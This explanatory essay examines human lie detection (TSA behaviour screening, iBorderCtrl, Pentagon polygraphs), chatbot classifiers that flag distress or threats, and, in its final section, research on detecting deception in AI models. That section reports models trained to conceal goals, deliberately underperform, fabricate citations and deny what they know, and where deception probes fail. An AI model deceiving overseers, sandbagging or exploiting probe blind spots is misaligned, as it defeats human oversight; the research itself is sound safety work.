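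Of the 25 SPOT officers whom GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret some of the behavioural signs differently. At the 49 airports that GAO analysed, officers referred between 0 and 26 passengers per 160 hours of work. TSA said that differences between airports, such as the mix of passengers, might explain some of this variation.

Over two years, officers at those airports referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They called the police in roughly 8,700 of those cases, and the police arrested 365 people, or 0.6% of the passengers referred. TSA's recorded reasons for arrest included forged documents, outstanding warrants and suspected drugs, but it had no category for terrorism. TSA officials said that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but that they rarely learned the results.

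The best evidence for SPOT came from a 2011 study by Homeland Security, TSA's parent department. It reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured. GAO found that the comparison was unfair. The same officers selected and screened both groups, so they knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. At one airport, officers chose the "random" passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind. Passengers selected for their behaviour also began the screening with most of the points needed for a police referral, while the others started at or near zero. Since only the police could make an arrest, the point system alone made arrests more likely in the SPOT group.

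The department disputed GAO's findings and called its analysis misleading. GAO replied that it had repeated the department's analysis and obtained much the same results. It objected to the data, which could not show whether the signs worked.

GAO also describes a small study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly selected ones to face further questioning, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers who had similar physical attributes. The researchers attributed the original result mainly to profiling.

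TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that only three of those sources provided valid evidence for the signs TSA cited them for, and that 28 of the signs had no valid evidence. Most of the sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and similar material. According to Techdirt's *There Is Simply No Scientific Backing For TSA's Behavioral Detection Program*, the Department of Homeland Security answered that officers could not ignore common-sense signs such as exposed wires on a passenger's body. Officers should check exposed wires, but this doesn't support other signs on the list, such as the way a person swallows.

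TSA abolished the separate behaviour detection officer job in fiscal year 2017 and moved the officers into its ordinary screening workforce, according to GAO. But GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that screeners could still refer passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception, and that TSA needed better checks against unlawful profiling.

### The EU's virtual border guards

The EU-funded project iBorderCtrl tried to automate this kind of judgment. An animated border guard questioned travellers, and AI analysed video of them for signs of lying. The project cost €4.5 million and its trial ended in 2019, according to The Star's *EU’s lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021). Travellers can be nervous at a border because they have missed a connection or struggle with the language, so the software faced the same difficulty as a polygraph examiner.

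Outsiders have had difficulty getting much of the evidence about how well the project worked. Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU agency responsible for documents about the project's ethics and legality. According to ARTICLE 19's *EU*, the agency gave him one document in full and part of another, and withheld many more to protect the companies' commercial interests. Breyer sued in March 2019.

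In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had not properly justified several of its refusals. As Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl* explains, the public could see passages that discussed the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, but other information stayed confidential to protect the companies' commercial interests. Breyer published the documents he obtained, many of them partly redacted, and appealed for more. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected his appeal in September 2023.

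A company has a commercial interest in hiding the results of a test that its product failed. If a border force used the product, a traveller accused of lying would need those results to contest the accusation.

### How a lie detector changes the person using it

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), a program trained on written statements told true ones from false ones more accurately than human judges did. The researchers also studied what people did when they could use such a program.

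Without the program, people were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. When they could ask for its opinion, accusations increased. Only 31% of participants asked, but most of those who did followed the advice. Among people who received the advice automatically, only 40% followed it, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. The people who asked may have trusted software more to begin with, or they may have already been suspicious and wanted support for an accusation. A border force could not count on its officers to be as sceptical as the people who received the advice automatically, especially if it had told them to trust the program.

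People who are reluctant to accuse others of lying protect honest speakers, even if they are bad at detecting lies. Suppose 1,000 people each make a statement, and 100 of them lie. A person who cannot detect lies but accuses only one speaker in ten will catch 10 liars and wrongly accuse 90 honest people. A program that flags 70% of lies and 30% of true statements is much better at telling them apart and will catch 70 liars, but it will wrongly flag 270 honest people. Whether the program is an improvement depends on what happens to the people it flags.

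Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies to test whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model, could tell when people were lying. They varied the kind of communication, the share of lies and the persona they gave the model. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, when it judged people talking about their feelings towards friends.

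Overall accuracy can hide a strong tendency to classify statements as lies. Tekip reports in *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* that the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of true statements, so it misclassified about 80% of true statements as lies. If 10% of speakers were lying, only about 11% of the people it flagged would be liars.

Michigan State University (2025) describes the experiments as having more than 19,000 AI participants, but these were all the same model playing different characters. Many runs can show precisely how that model behaves, but they are weak evidence about other models. Much stronger models are now available, and they might detect lies better by noticing contradictions or comparing a story with known facts. GAO's 2013 review found some promise in a similar approach for human interviewers, who can ask questions that a liar has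 not prepared for. Unlike a nervous expression, the answers give investigators something to check.

### The Pentagon's new polygraph

The US military is still trying to build a better lie detector. The agency that vets its staff has asked for $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph Next (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*). It wants sensors that take readings from a distance and AI that scores the results. Congress had not approved the money by late September 2026. One prototype the Pentagon commissioned in 2023 measures heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras. Another tracks head movement, skin temperature and the activity of facial pores.

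The plans may involve less reading of faces than before. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that presentation slides and earlier statements described AI that would analyse text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. After Sternstein asked about criticism of this work, the agency said that its current research did not include large language models, facial action coding, brief "micro-expressions" or voice analysis. It did not mention other AI models in the slides that look for deceptive patterns in speech and writing, and it said it would keep watching the technologies it had left out.

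The Pentagon has also tested EyeDetect, a commercial product that measures people's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* reports that tests on military intelligence personnel gave mixed results. The Pentagon responded by commissioning a new algorithm and later planned a field trial with questions relevant to the Texas-Mexico border. Its budget documents for fiscal year 2026 still describe the research but list no new money for it. According to The Intercept (2023), a member of the manufacturer's advisory board said in 2020 that he didn't use EyeDetect because its data were limited and came mostly from one laboratory.

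AI scoring could make results more consistent from one examiner to the next, but a fast heartbeat would still have many causes. The National Research Council expected only modest gains from better polygraph techniques for this reason, and sensors that read the same signals from across a room have the same limitation.

The Pentagon has increasingly used the polygraph to look for the sources of leaks to the press, and in September 2026 The New York Times reported that about 50 officers on the Joint Staff had taken the test. If one of the 50 had leaked something and the test performed as well as in the committee's table, it would have an 80% chance of catching the leaker at the sensitive threshold, but about eight loyal officers would also fail. An officer who failed would have about a 9% chance of being the leaker. This is far better than the odds in the search for spies, because the group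 is small and includes a leaker, but failing the test would still be a poor reason to end an officer's career.

### Whether weak lie detectors are worth using

Defenders of lie detectors can accept most of these figures. One argument for EyeDetect, quoted by The Intercept, is that bodily responses could not distinguish liars from truthful people unless they were correlated with lying. This is true, and it explains why polygraphs do better than chance in the laboratory. But the committee's hypothetical polygraph is also strongly correlated with lying, and about 99.5% of the people who fail it at the sensitive threshold are innocent.

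A better argument is that the tests can help agencies decide whom to investigate. If the agency in the table investigated the 1,606 people who failed at the sensitive threshold, it could find eight spies. Investigating the same number at random would find between one and two on average. Such triage is worthwhile if the next step is accurate, cheap and harmless. In medicine, doctors can often follow a weak screening test with a better one, but the committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. Investigators may find no evidence against a loyal employee and still be unable to clear them.

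An airport search does less harm to each person than a long security investigation. SPOT's extra screening took an average of 13 minutes, so 61,000 referrals used about 13,000 hours of passengers' time. That might be justified if it stopped an attack, but TSA had no good evidence that its officers would find an attacker more often than random searches would. Random searches would also be less likely to single out passengers for how they look.

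Human judgment is a weak standard of comparison because people are right only 54% of the time. A polygraph probably does better when investigators ask about a specific incident. But security agencies can check records instead of relying on an officer's impression of someone's face. According to Biometric Update, an official of the Pentagon's vetting agency said at a 2024 media event that automated record checks were revealing possible problems with "secret" clearance holders about seven years sooner than the old periodic reviews did. An arrest record can also be wrong or irrelevant, but the employee can dispute it with evidence.

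The claim that polygraphs deter spies is the hardest to test, because researchers would have to count people who decided not to spy. The committee thought polygraphs probably deter some of them, but found strikingly little research on what makes deterrence work. A lenient threshold might preserve much of the effect while failing few loyal employees, as long as people don't learn that hardly anyone fails. It would also let most spies through, so an agency would have to keep its other precautions and give little weight to a pass. Polygraphs might also discourage some honest people from working there, including scientists whom the agency would struggle to replace.

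An agency that uses the polygraph as a deterrent also has a reason to keep the test's error rates secret, since publishing them could make people fear the test less. The agency's own managers may then come to believe in the test too. The committee warned that such overconfidence could lead agencies to relax other security measures, which would help the spies the polygraph had missed.

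## Inferring distress and intent from what people write to chatbots

People often tell chatbots about their worst thoughts without being asked. Chatbot companies now search these conversations for signs that a user is suicidal, losing touch with reality, too attached to the chatbot, under 18 or planning to hurt someone. They do this to protect people, but they still have to infer a state of mind from indirect evidence.

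Words can be much better evidence than a face. Someone who writes "I don't want to be alive any more" about themselves has given a self-report, which researchers use to check readings of faces. But the same sentence could be dialogue for a novel, or a message from a friend that a worried user has pasted in. Some people in danger never write anything like it.

### From a message to a response

Companies usually start with a classifier, a small AI model that scans a conversation for signs of a particular problem. If the signs are strong enough to pass a threshold, the company responds.

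Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a classifier for suicide and self-harm that triggers a banner with links to helplines. According to Anthropic's protocol, the banner can also appear when a user is writing fiction about suicide or wants to help someone else. The company therefore doesn't have to work out whether the user is suicidal, and it says Claude is not meant to diagnose anyone.

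OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has a wider range of responses. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag an account or conversation, which trained staff then read in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a longer investigation. If they find an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

ChatGPT steers people who want to hurt themselves towards help, while threats to others can lead to a police report, as Gizmodo reported of an earlier version of OpenAI's policy. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a friend or relative for OpenAI to contact if the adult seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026)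 says that a person reviews every case before the alert goes out and that the alert includes no chat details. It also says that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

### What OpenAI's figures were checked against

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 700 of every million users active in a typical week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 1,500 per million had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 1,500 per million seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlapped, and OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

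Small errors matter a great deal when cases are this rare. Suppose that 500 of every million users were planning suicide, and that a classifier found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,500 people, the same as OpenAI's estimate, and two thirds of them would be false positives. The true number could also be higher than the estimate, because some people hide their plans. OpenAI didn't publish the error rates that would help outsiders judge the estimate. It compared its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and said it had to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases.

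More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from an older one. The company reports that the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the distress estimates, because the clinicians were judging whether the replies were desirable, not whether the users were ill.

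Even if the clinicians had read the users' messages and all agreed that someone sounded manic, they would have been agreeing about a transcript, just as raters agree about a face. A clinician would have to examine the user to find out whether they were manic, and researchers would have to follow up with people flagged as suicidal to find out whether they later harmed themselves. OpenAI's post doesn't report any such examination or follow-up.

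The missing checks matter less for the claim that ChatGPT's replies improved, because a psychologist can recognise a good reply to a message about suicide without knowing what the person who wrote it will do next.

### The record of predicting suicide

Psychiatrists have been trying to predict suicide for much longer than AI companies have. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years that had followed people over time. The risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over that period. However, few of the studies had combined several risk factors. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 review, points out that no therapist would judge a patient by one or two factors alone.

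Franklin and colleagues recommended that researchers use machine learning to combine many factors, but the results since then have been disappointing. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies with a total of 35 million records. In the studies that followed groups of people and predicted suicide, the algorithms flagged about 45% of those who later died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. Only 6% of the people flagged died by suicide.

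The main difficulty is the low base rate, as it was in the search for spies among 10,000 employees. Spittal and colleagues calculated what would happen with an algorithm that was ten times as likely to flag someone who went on to harm themselves or die as someone who did not, which is slightly better than the algorithms they reviewed:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Share of flags that are correct |
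|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

They conclude that the algorithms are no better than older risk questionnaires, and not accurate enough to screen people or decide who gets treatment. Most of the studies they reviewed also had weaknesses that could have biased the results. An earlier review by Belsher and colleagues, quoted in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, found that such models classified people accurately overall but that their accuracy in predicting a future suicide was "near zero". Both can be true because suicide is rare, so a model that predicted no suicides at all would still be right about nearly everyone.

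Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They found 167 prediction models. Researchers had tested only 14 of these on new groups of people, but five of the 14 performed well. They also cite the argument that mental health services can't afford to treat everyone intensively, so someone has to decide who is most at risk, which clinicians now do by subjective judgment alone.

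The two reviews differ more on how to use the numbers than on the numbers themselves. In about 81% of comparisons in the tests on new groups, a typical model gave a higher risk score to a person who later harmed themselves or died than to one who didn't. Such a model could help a clinic decide whom to phone first, even if most people at the top of its list would never have attempted suicide. But a high score would be a bad reason to keep someone in hospital against their will.

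Most of these models use health records, so the results may not apply directly to chatbots. Records show past events, such as a hospital stay last year, while a conversation may reveal that someone feels desperate tonight. Predictions over a few days would be more useful, but the base rate would be lower. Spittal and colleagues note that about 6.5% of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks.

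Chatbot companies would also struggle to learn from experience because they seldom find out what happened to a user who stopped writing. Also, if a user calls a helpline because of a banner and feels better, a correct flag may look like a false positive.

### Different people asking the same question

Intent to misuse a chatbot is even harder to infer than distress. A network administrator and a criminal might both ask which software flaws attackers are exploiting this month. If they use the same words, no classifier can distinguish them by that message alone, however much data it was trained on. The rest of the conversation may help. OpenAI says some risks become clear only over many messages, but it also says automated systems can pick up warning signs "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

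Anthropic tested how Claude handles requests related to suicide and self-harm by writing prompts that were clearly dangerous, clearly harmless, or unclear in intent. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of the dangerous prompts and refused only 0.075% of the harmless ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude gauges users' intent well. But the test's designers decided what each imaginary user intended, much as a photographer decides that a posed face is angry. The scores show that Claude can recognise clear cases, while Anthropic acknowledges that real users' intentions are "often genuinely ambiguous".

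A company that restricts certain information for everyone doesn't have to infer which of the users asking for it are dangerous. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). This will make ChatGPT less useful to people with harmless reasons for asking, such as historians.

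### Checking who someone is

Age is easier to check than intent because documents record it. ChatGPT uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18, and moves those who seem to be minors to a more restricted version. A misclassified adult can prove their age through Persona, an age verification company. This is a reasonable use of a weak inference because a better test is available to correct mistakes, unlike for the loyal employees who failed a polygraph. The adult still has to give personal information to another company to get the full service back.

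However, this process corrects only the mistake of placing an adult in the teenage version, because a 15-year-old placed in the adult version has no reason to complain. OpenAI could measure both errors by comparing its predictions with the documented ages of a sample of users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company's announcement didn't say how many people it had wrongly placed in the teenage version.

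Companies could also check credentials before giving out sensitive information. A user who wants details of a software flaw might have to show that they work for a security firm. The company would then rely on a fact it can verify, and would know whom to hold responsible if something went wrong. But a credential doesn't show what someone plans to do. An employee of a security firm could still misuse the information, and a student with a good reason to ask might have no credential. Companies would still need to watch for signs of misuse, though they could give them less weight when they know who the user is.

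No document can prove whether a user is in distress, so companies have to rely on what the user writes or ask them directly.

### A flag that OpenAI did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it. OpenAI did ban the account. Police allege that the same person killed eight people in the town in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not refer the suspect to the police before the attack.

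OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral. The Standard quotes that threshold as a "credible or imminent plan" to seriously harm others, while The Decoder quotes it as a "credible and imminent risk". A believable plan with no date could meet the first standard but not the second.

The law firm Edelson argues in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that OpenAI's leaders had a warning and chose not to pass it on. Edelson is an advocate, but its basic point is hard to dismiss because OpenAI had more than a classifier's score. Its staff had read the messages, and some were worried enough to want to call the police. The ban also did little to protect anyone. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the suspect later had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.

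Still, the attack doesn't prove that the warning was strong. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. If there were thousands, a rule that would have reported this suspect to the police would also have reported thousands of innocent people. Such a rule might be justified if officers began by quietly checking records, but not if they began with an armed visit.

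By April 2026, OpenAI described its criteria for police referrals as flexible enough to cover users who never state a target, a method and a time. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI didn't break these down by outcome, so the figure doesn't show how many involved someone dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish its first full report on the subject in early 2027.

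### Lawsuits and wrongful reports

AI companies are under growing pressure to act on warning signs. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a series of lawsuits over young people who had been harmed or had died, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The case for a duty to act is strongest when a company already scans conversations and its staff have seen a threat. A therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone may have a legal duty to protect the potential victim, and it's hard to see why a company in the same position should be free to do nothing.

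A 2026 case shows how a chatbot company's report to law enforcement can help. A former financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, its staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). Detectives then compared the conversations with text messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The woman could tell police how he had behaved and show them his messages, so they did not have to rely on the ChatGPT conversations alone.

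Other cases are harder to assess. In autumn 2026, Florida deputies arrested a woman who had allegedly threatened in a conversation with Claude to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*). Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reports that she treated Claude like a diary and that Anthropic had not confirmed the case. She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The threat may have been serious, or she may have been writing down an angry fantasy that she never expected anyone to read. A court can consider this, but only after her arrest.

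Critics also worry about surveillance. Tech Policy Press notes that people have used child safety as a "cudgel" to weaken privacy protections before. Huxiu warns that users who fear being reported may censor themselves, so that people who need help hide the signs. If so, using the classifier to report users would make it less accurate. Users also can't easily find out what would get them reported. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a commentary from December 2026, says that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either.

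Lawsuits may push companies to report too much. The family of someone who died can sue over a missed warning, and newspapers will cover the case. But someone the police questioned for no good reason may never learn which sentence caused it, and may prefer not to discuss it publicly.

### What a weak signal can justify

The right response to a flag depends on how it affects people flagged by mistake. If 6% of flags are correct, there are about 16 wrong flags for each correct one, and if 0.1% are correct, there are 999. Most of those 999 people would lose only a few seconds to a banner, so showing one could be worthwhile even if it rarely helps anyone, but the same signal could not justify 999 mistaken police visits.

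| Response | What a wrong flag costs | What should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline | A moment's annoyance | Any mention of suicide or self-harm |
| Alerting a person the user chose | Embarrassment and some loss of privacy | The user's consent and a human review |
| Closing an account | Loss of the service and an implied accusation | A clear breach of a published rule, and a chance to appeal |
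| Calling the police | Possible arrest, or a frightening visit | A specific threat, a human review and, where possible, other evidence |

Research on suicide supports starting with offers of help. Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who has harmed themselves and offer effective follow-up care, instead of sorting patients by predicted risk. They cite a simulation in which contacting people and following up with them could be cost-effective even if the test that selected them caught only 17% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else. But a banner may not work as well as a call from a clinic, and Anthropic has not said how many people contact a helpline after seeing one. Some users may find a banner cold and stop talking about how they feel.

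Human review makes serious mistakes less likely, but it means that a stranger reads a private conversation, so the user loses some privacy even if staff dismiss the flag. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information for this reason. Human review also can't make an ambiguous message clear. Reviewers who read the Tumbler Ridge messages disagreed about them, and more reviewers might have disagreed too.

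Punishing someone because a classifier flags them as unstable or likely to be violent is not defensible, since most of the people it flags may be neither. A company has better grounds to close an account when the user has threatened someone, because reviewers can read the threat and the user can explain it on appeal. The police sometimes have to act before anyone can be sure, and a message that names a victim and a date may be enough to justify acting. Even then, the company should tell the police what the user wrote and what it doesn't know, so that officers don't treat a suspicion as an established fact.

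## Detecting lies and intent in AI systems

Chatbots can also mislead the people who use them, and AI companies want to know when this happens. Before releasing a model, they also want to know whether it conceals a goal from its developers or behaves well only during tests. Asking the model isn't enough, because a model that concealed a goal would presumably also deny having one. Researchers are therefore building deception detectors for AI systems. Like polygraph examiners, they face the problem that signs of lying can have other causes, but they can do experiments that would be impossible with people.

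### Errors, roles and lies

Suppose a chatbot says that film-makers staged the 1969 Moon landing. The statement would be an error if the chatbot learned it from its training data, and a lie if the chatbot represents the landing as real and is trying to mislead the user. The user may also have asked it to play a conspiracy theorist. The chatbot could use the same words in all three cases.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, even if the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Both definitions require the model to have beliefs. Smith and colleagues say a system has a belief to the extent that assuming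 so helps predict its behaviour. This avoids the question of whether the system is conscious, but it also means that one false sentence is very little evidence of a lie.

Smith and colleagues use examples from animals and people to illustrate the problem. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect doing anything. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. Some AI models that researchers describe as deceptive may be more like the opossum. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe something false.

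Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. In one test from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the US president whether a secure facility has been breached. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also wrote "I snap to attention" and described the agent's steady voice. This would count as dishonest under MASK, though Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as an invitation to write fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher had.

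A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake.

A researcher who labels all these answers as lies may end up with a detector of role-play or reflexes. Researchers raised this worry soon after the first detectors appeared. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two early methods for finding out what language models believe, and reported that both failed to generalise in basic ways. They argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if the models did have beliefs.

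### Actions, written reasoning and questions

One way to test for a belief is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if the belief were present. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

Cooney and colleagues did something similar with models they had trained to treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. They asked one model to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The model used the feminine form, although it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. This is better evidence than the denial alone, because the supposed belief affected a task that did not mention gender. However, across a range of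 such tasks, the gender models based on the better of two Qwen models behaved as intended 78% of the time.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In its reasoning, the gender model wrote that it knew the user was female and should deny it, which is strong evidence of deception. But written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Smith and colleagues add that if researchers use it to decide which answers are lies, they will label as honest every deception that the model doesn't write out. They could then build a detector that finds only written-out deceptions, and their own tests would never reveal this.

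Cooney and colleagues describe a similar circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes something other than what it says, which already requires a kind of lie detection. Their test cases therefore include only lies that someone can detect in at least one way, and the lies that matter most may not be detectable at all.

Researchers can also question the model, most simply by asking whether it just lied. This works well on models that readily admit lying. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) instead asked dozens of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and trained a classifier on how strongly the model leaned towards yes or no. The classifier needs no access to the model's internal activity and no theory of why lying should affect the answers, so it relies entirely on criterion validity.

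### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The probe converts one of these lists into a single score.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a widely copied version in 2025. According to Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt it, the procedure works roughly like this:

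1. The researchers take a factual statement and show it to the model twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive.
2. They cut off the end of the statement and record the activations for the last few remaining tokens at one layer.
3. They repeat this for many statements and fit a classifier that gives low scores to the "honest" activations and high scores to the "deceptive" ones.
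4. They run the probe on ordinary, harmless conversations and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of them.
5. They test it on new conversations, averaging the scores over all the tokens in the model's reply.

The classifier in the third step is usually a logistic regression. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and calculates

$$p(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

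The formula gives a number between 0 and 1, but as with "angry, 87%", the number depends on what the researchers labelled as deceptive.

Developers have to fit a probe to each model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the Goldowsky-Dill probe using layer 22 of one Llama model. A search for the best settings selected layer 47 in one Qwen model and layer 20 in another.

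Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens from all the conversations instead of one average score per conversation. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2%, which is still far better than chance but means it missed more than a quarter of the deceptive replies.

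### Lies on request

Posed faces were poor training data for emotion recognition because the label recorded what a person was asked to show. Many probes have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the statements in the procedure above are true under both instructions. The "deceptive" examples are therefore just true statements that follow an instruction to be dishonest.

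Cooney and colleagues measured how well such detectors work on other kinds of lying. They first tested four detectors on 31 models prompted to lie about trivia questions. All four tended to do better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something, such as the fact that they invented academic citations or deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. They scored the detectors by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

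The Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained lies, and the method based on unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This detector had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

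Training explains only part of the drop. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was also close to chance when the researchers prompted a model to keep the user's gender secret, so it may be poor at detecting that kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The threshold was also part of the problem. The probe scored a random lie higher than a random honest answer about 75% of the time, so its scores contained some information that was lost when the threshold was applied.

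Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of different kinds of lies for testing detectors. Cooney and colleagues report that both the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions performed close to chance in many of its settings. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai show how much the result depends on the kind of lie. They trained a probe on conversations containing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested it on four parts of Liars' Bench. The scores below, for an early and a later layer of one Mistral model, give the chance that the probe ranks a lie above an honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing.

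| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is human or an AI, when told to convince the user | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

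The right-hand column shows that the activations usually contained enough information to separate the lies from the honest answers, although the probes in that column read the activations after a follow-up question and may have relied on cues peculiar to each test. A probe trained on other lies often could not use that information. On denials of hazardous knowledge, it did much worse than guessing because it consistently rated honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Reversing its scores would raise 0.13 to 0.87 for this kind of lie, but would make it useless for the first kind.

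Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found more encouraging evidence by giving a Llama model scenarios with an incentive to mislead the user but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.89 on these cases, by the same average that Cooney and colleagues used, while a probe trained on unprompted deception scored 0.93. Instructed deception was therefore a better guide to unprompted deception than posed faces are to real feelings.

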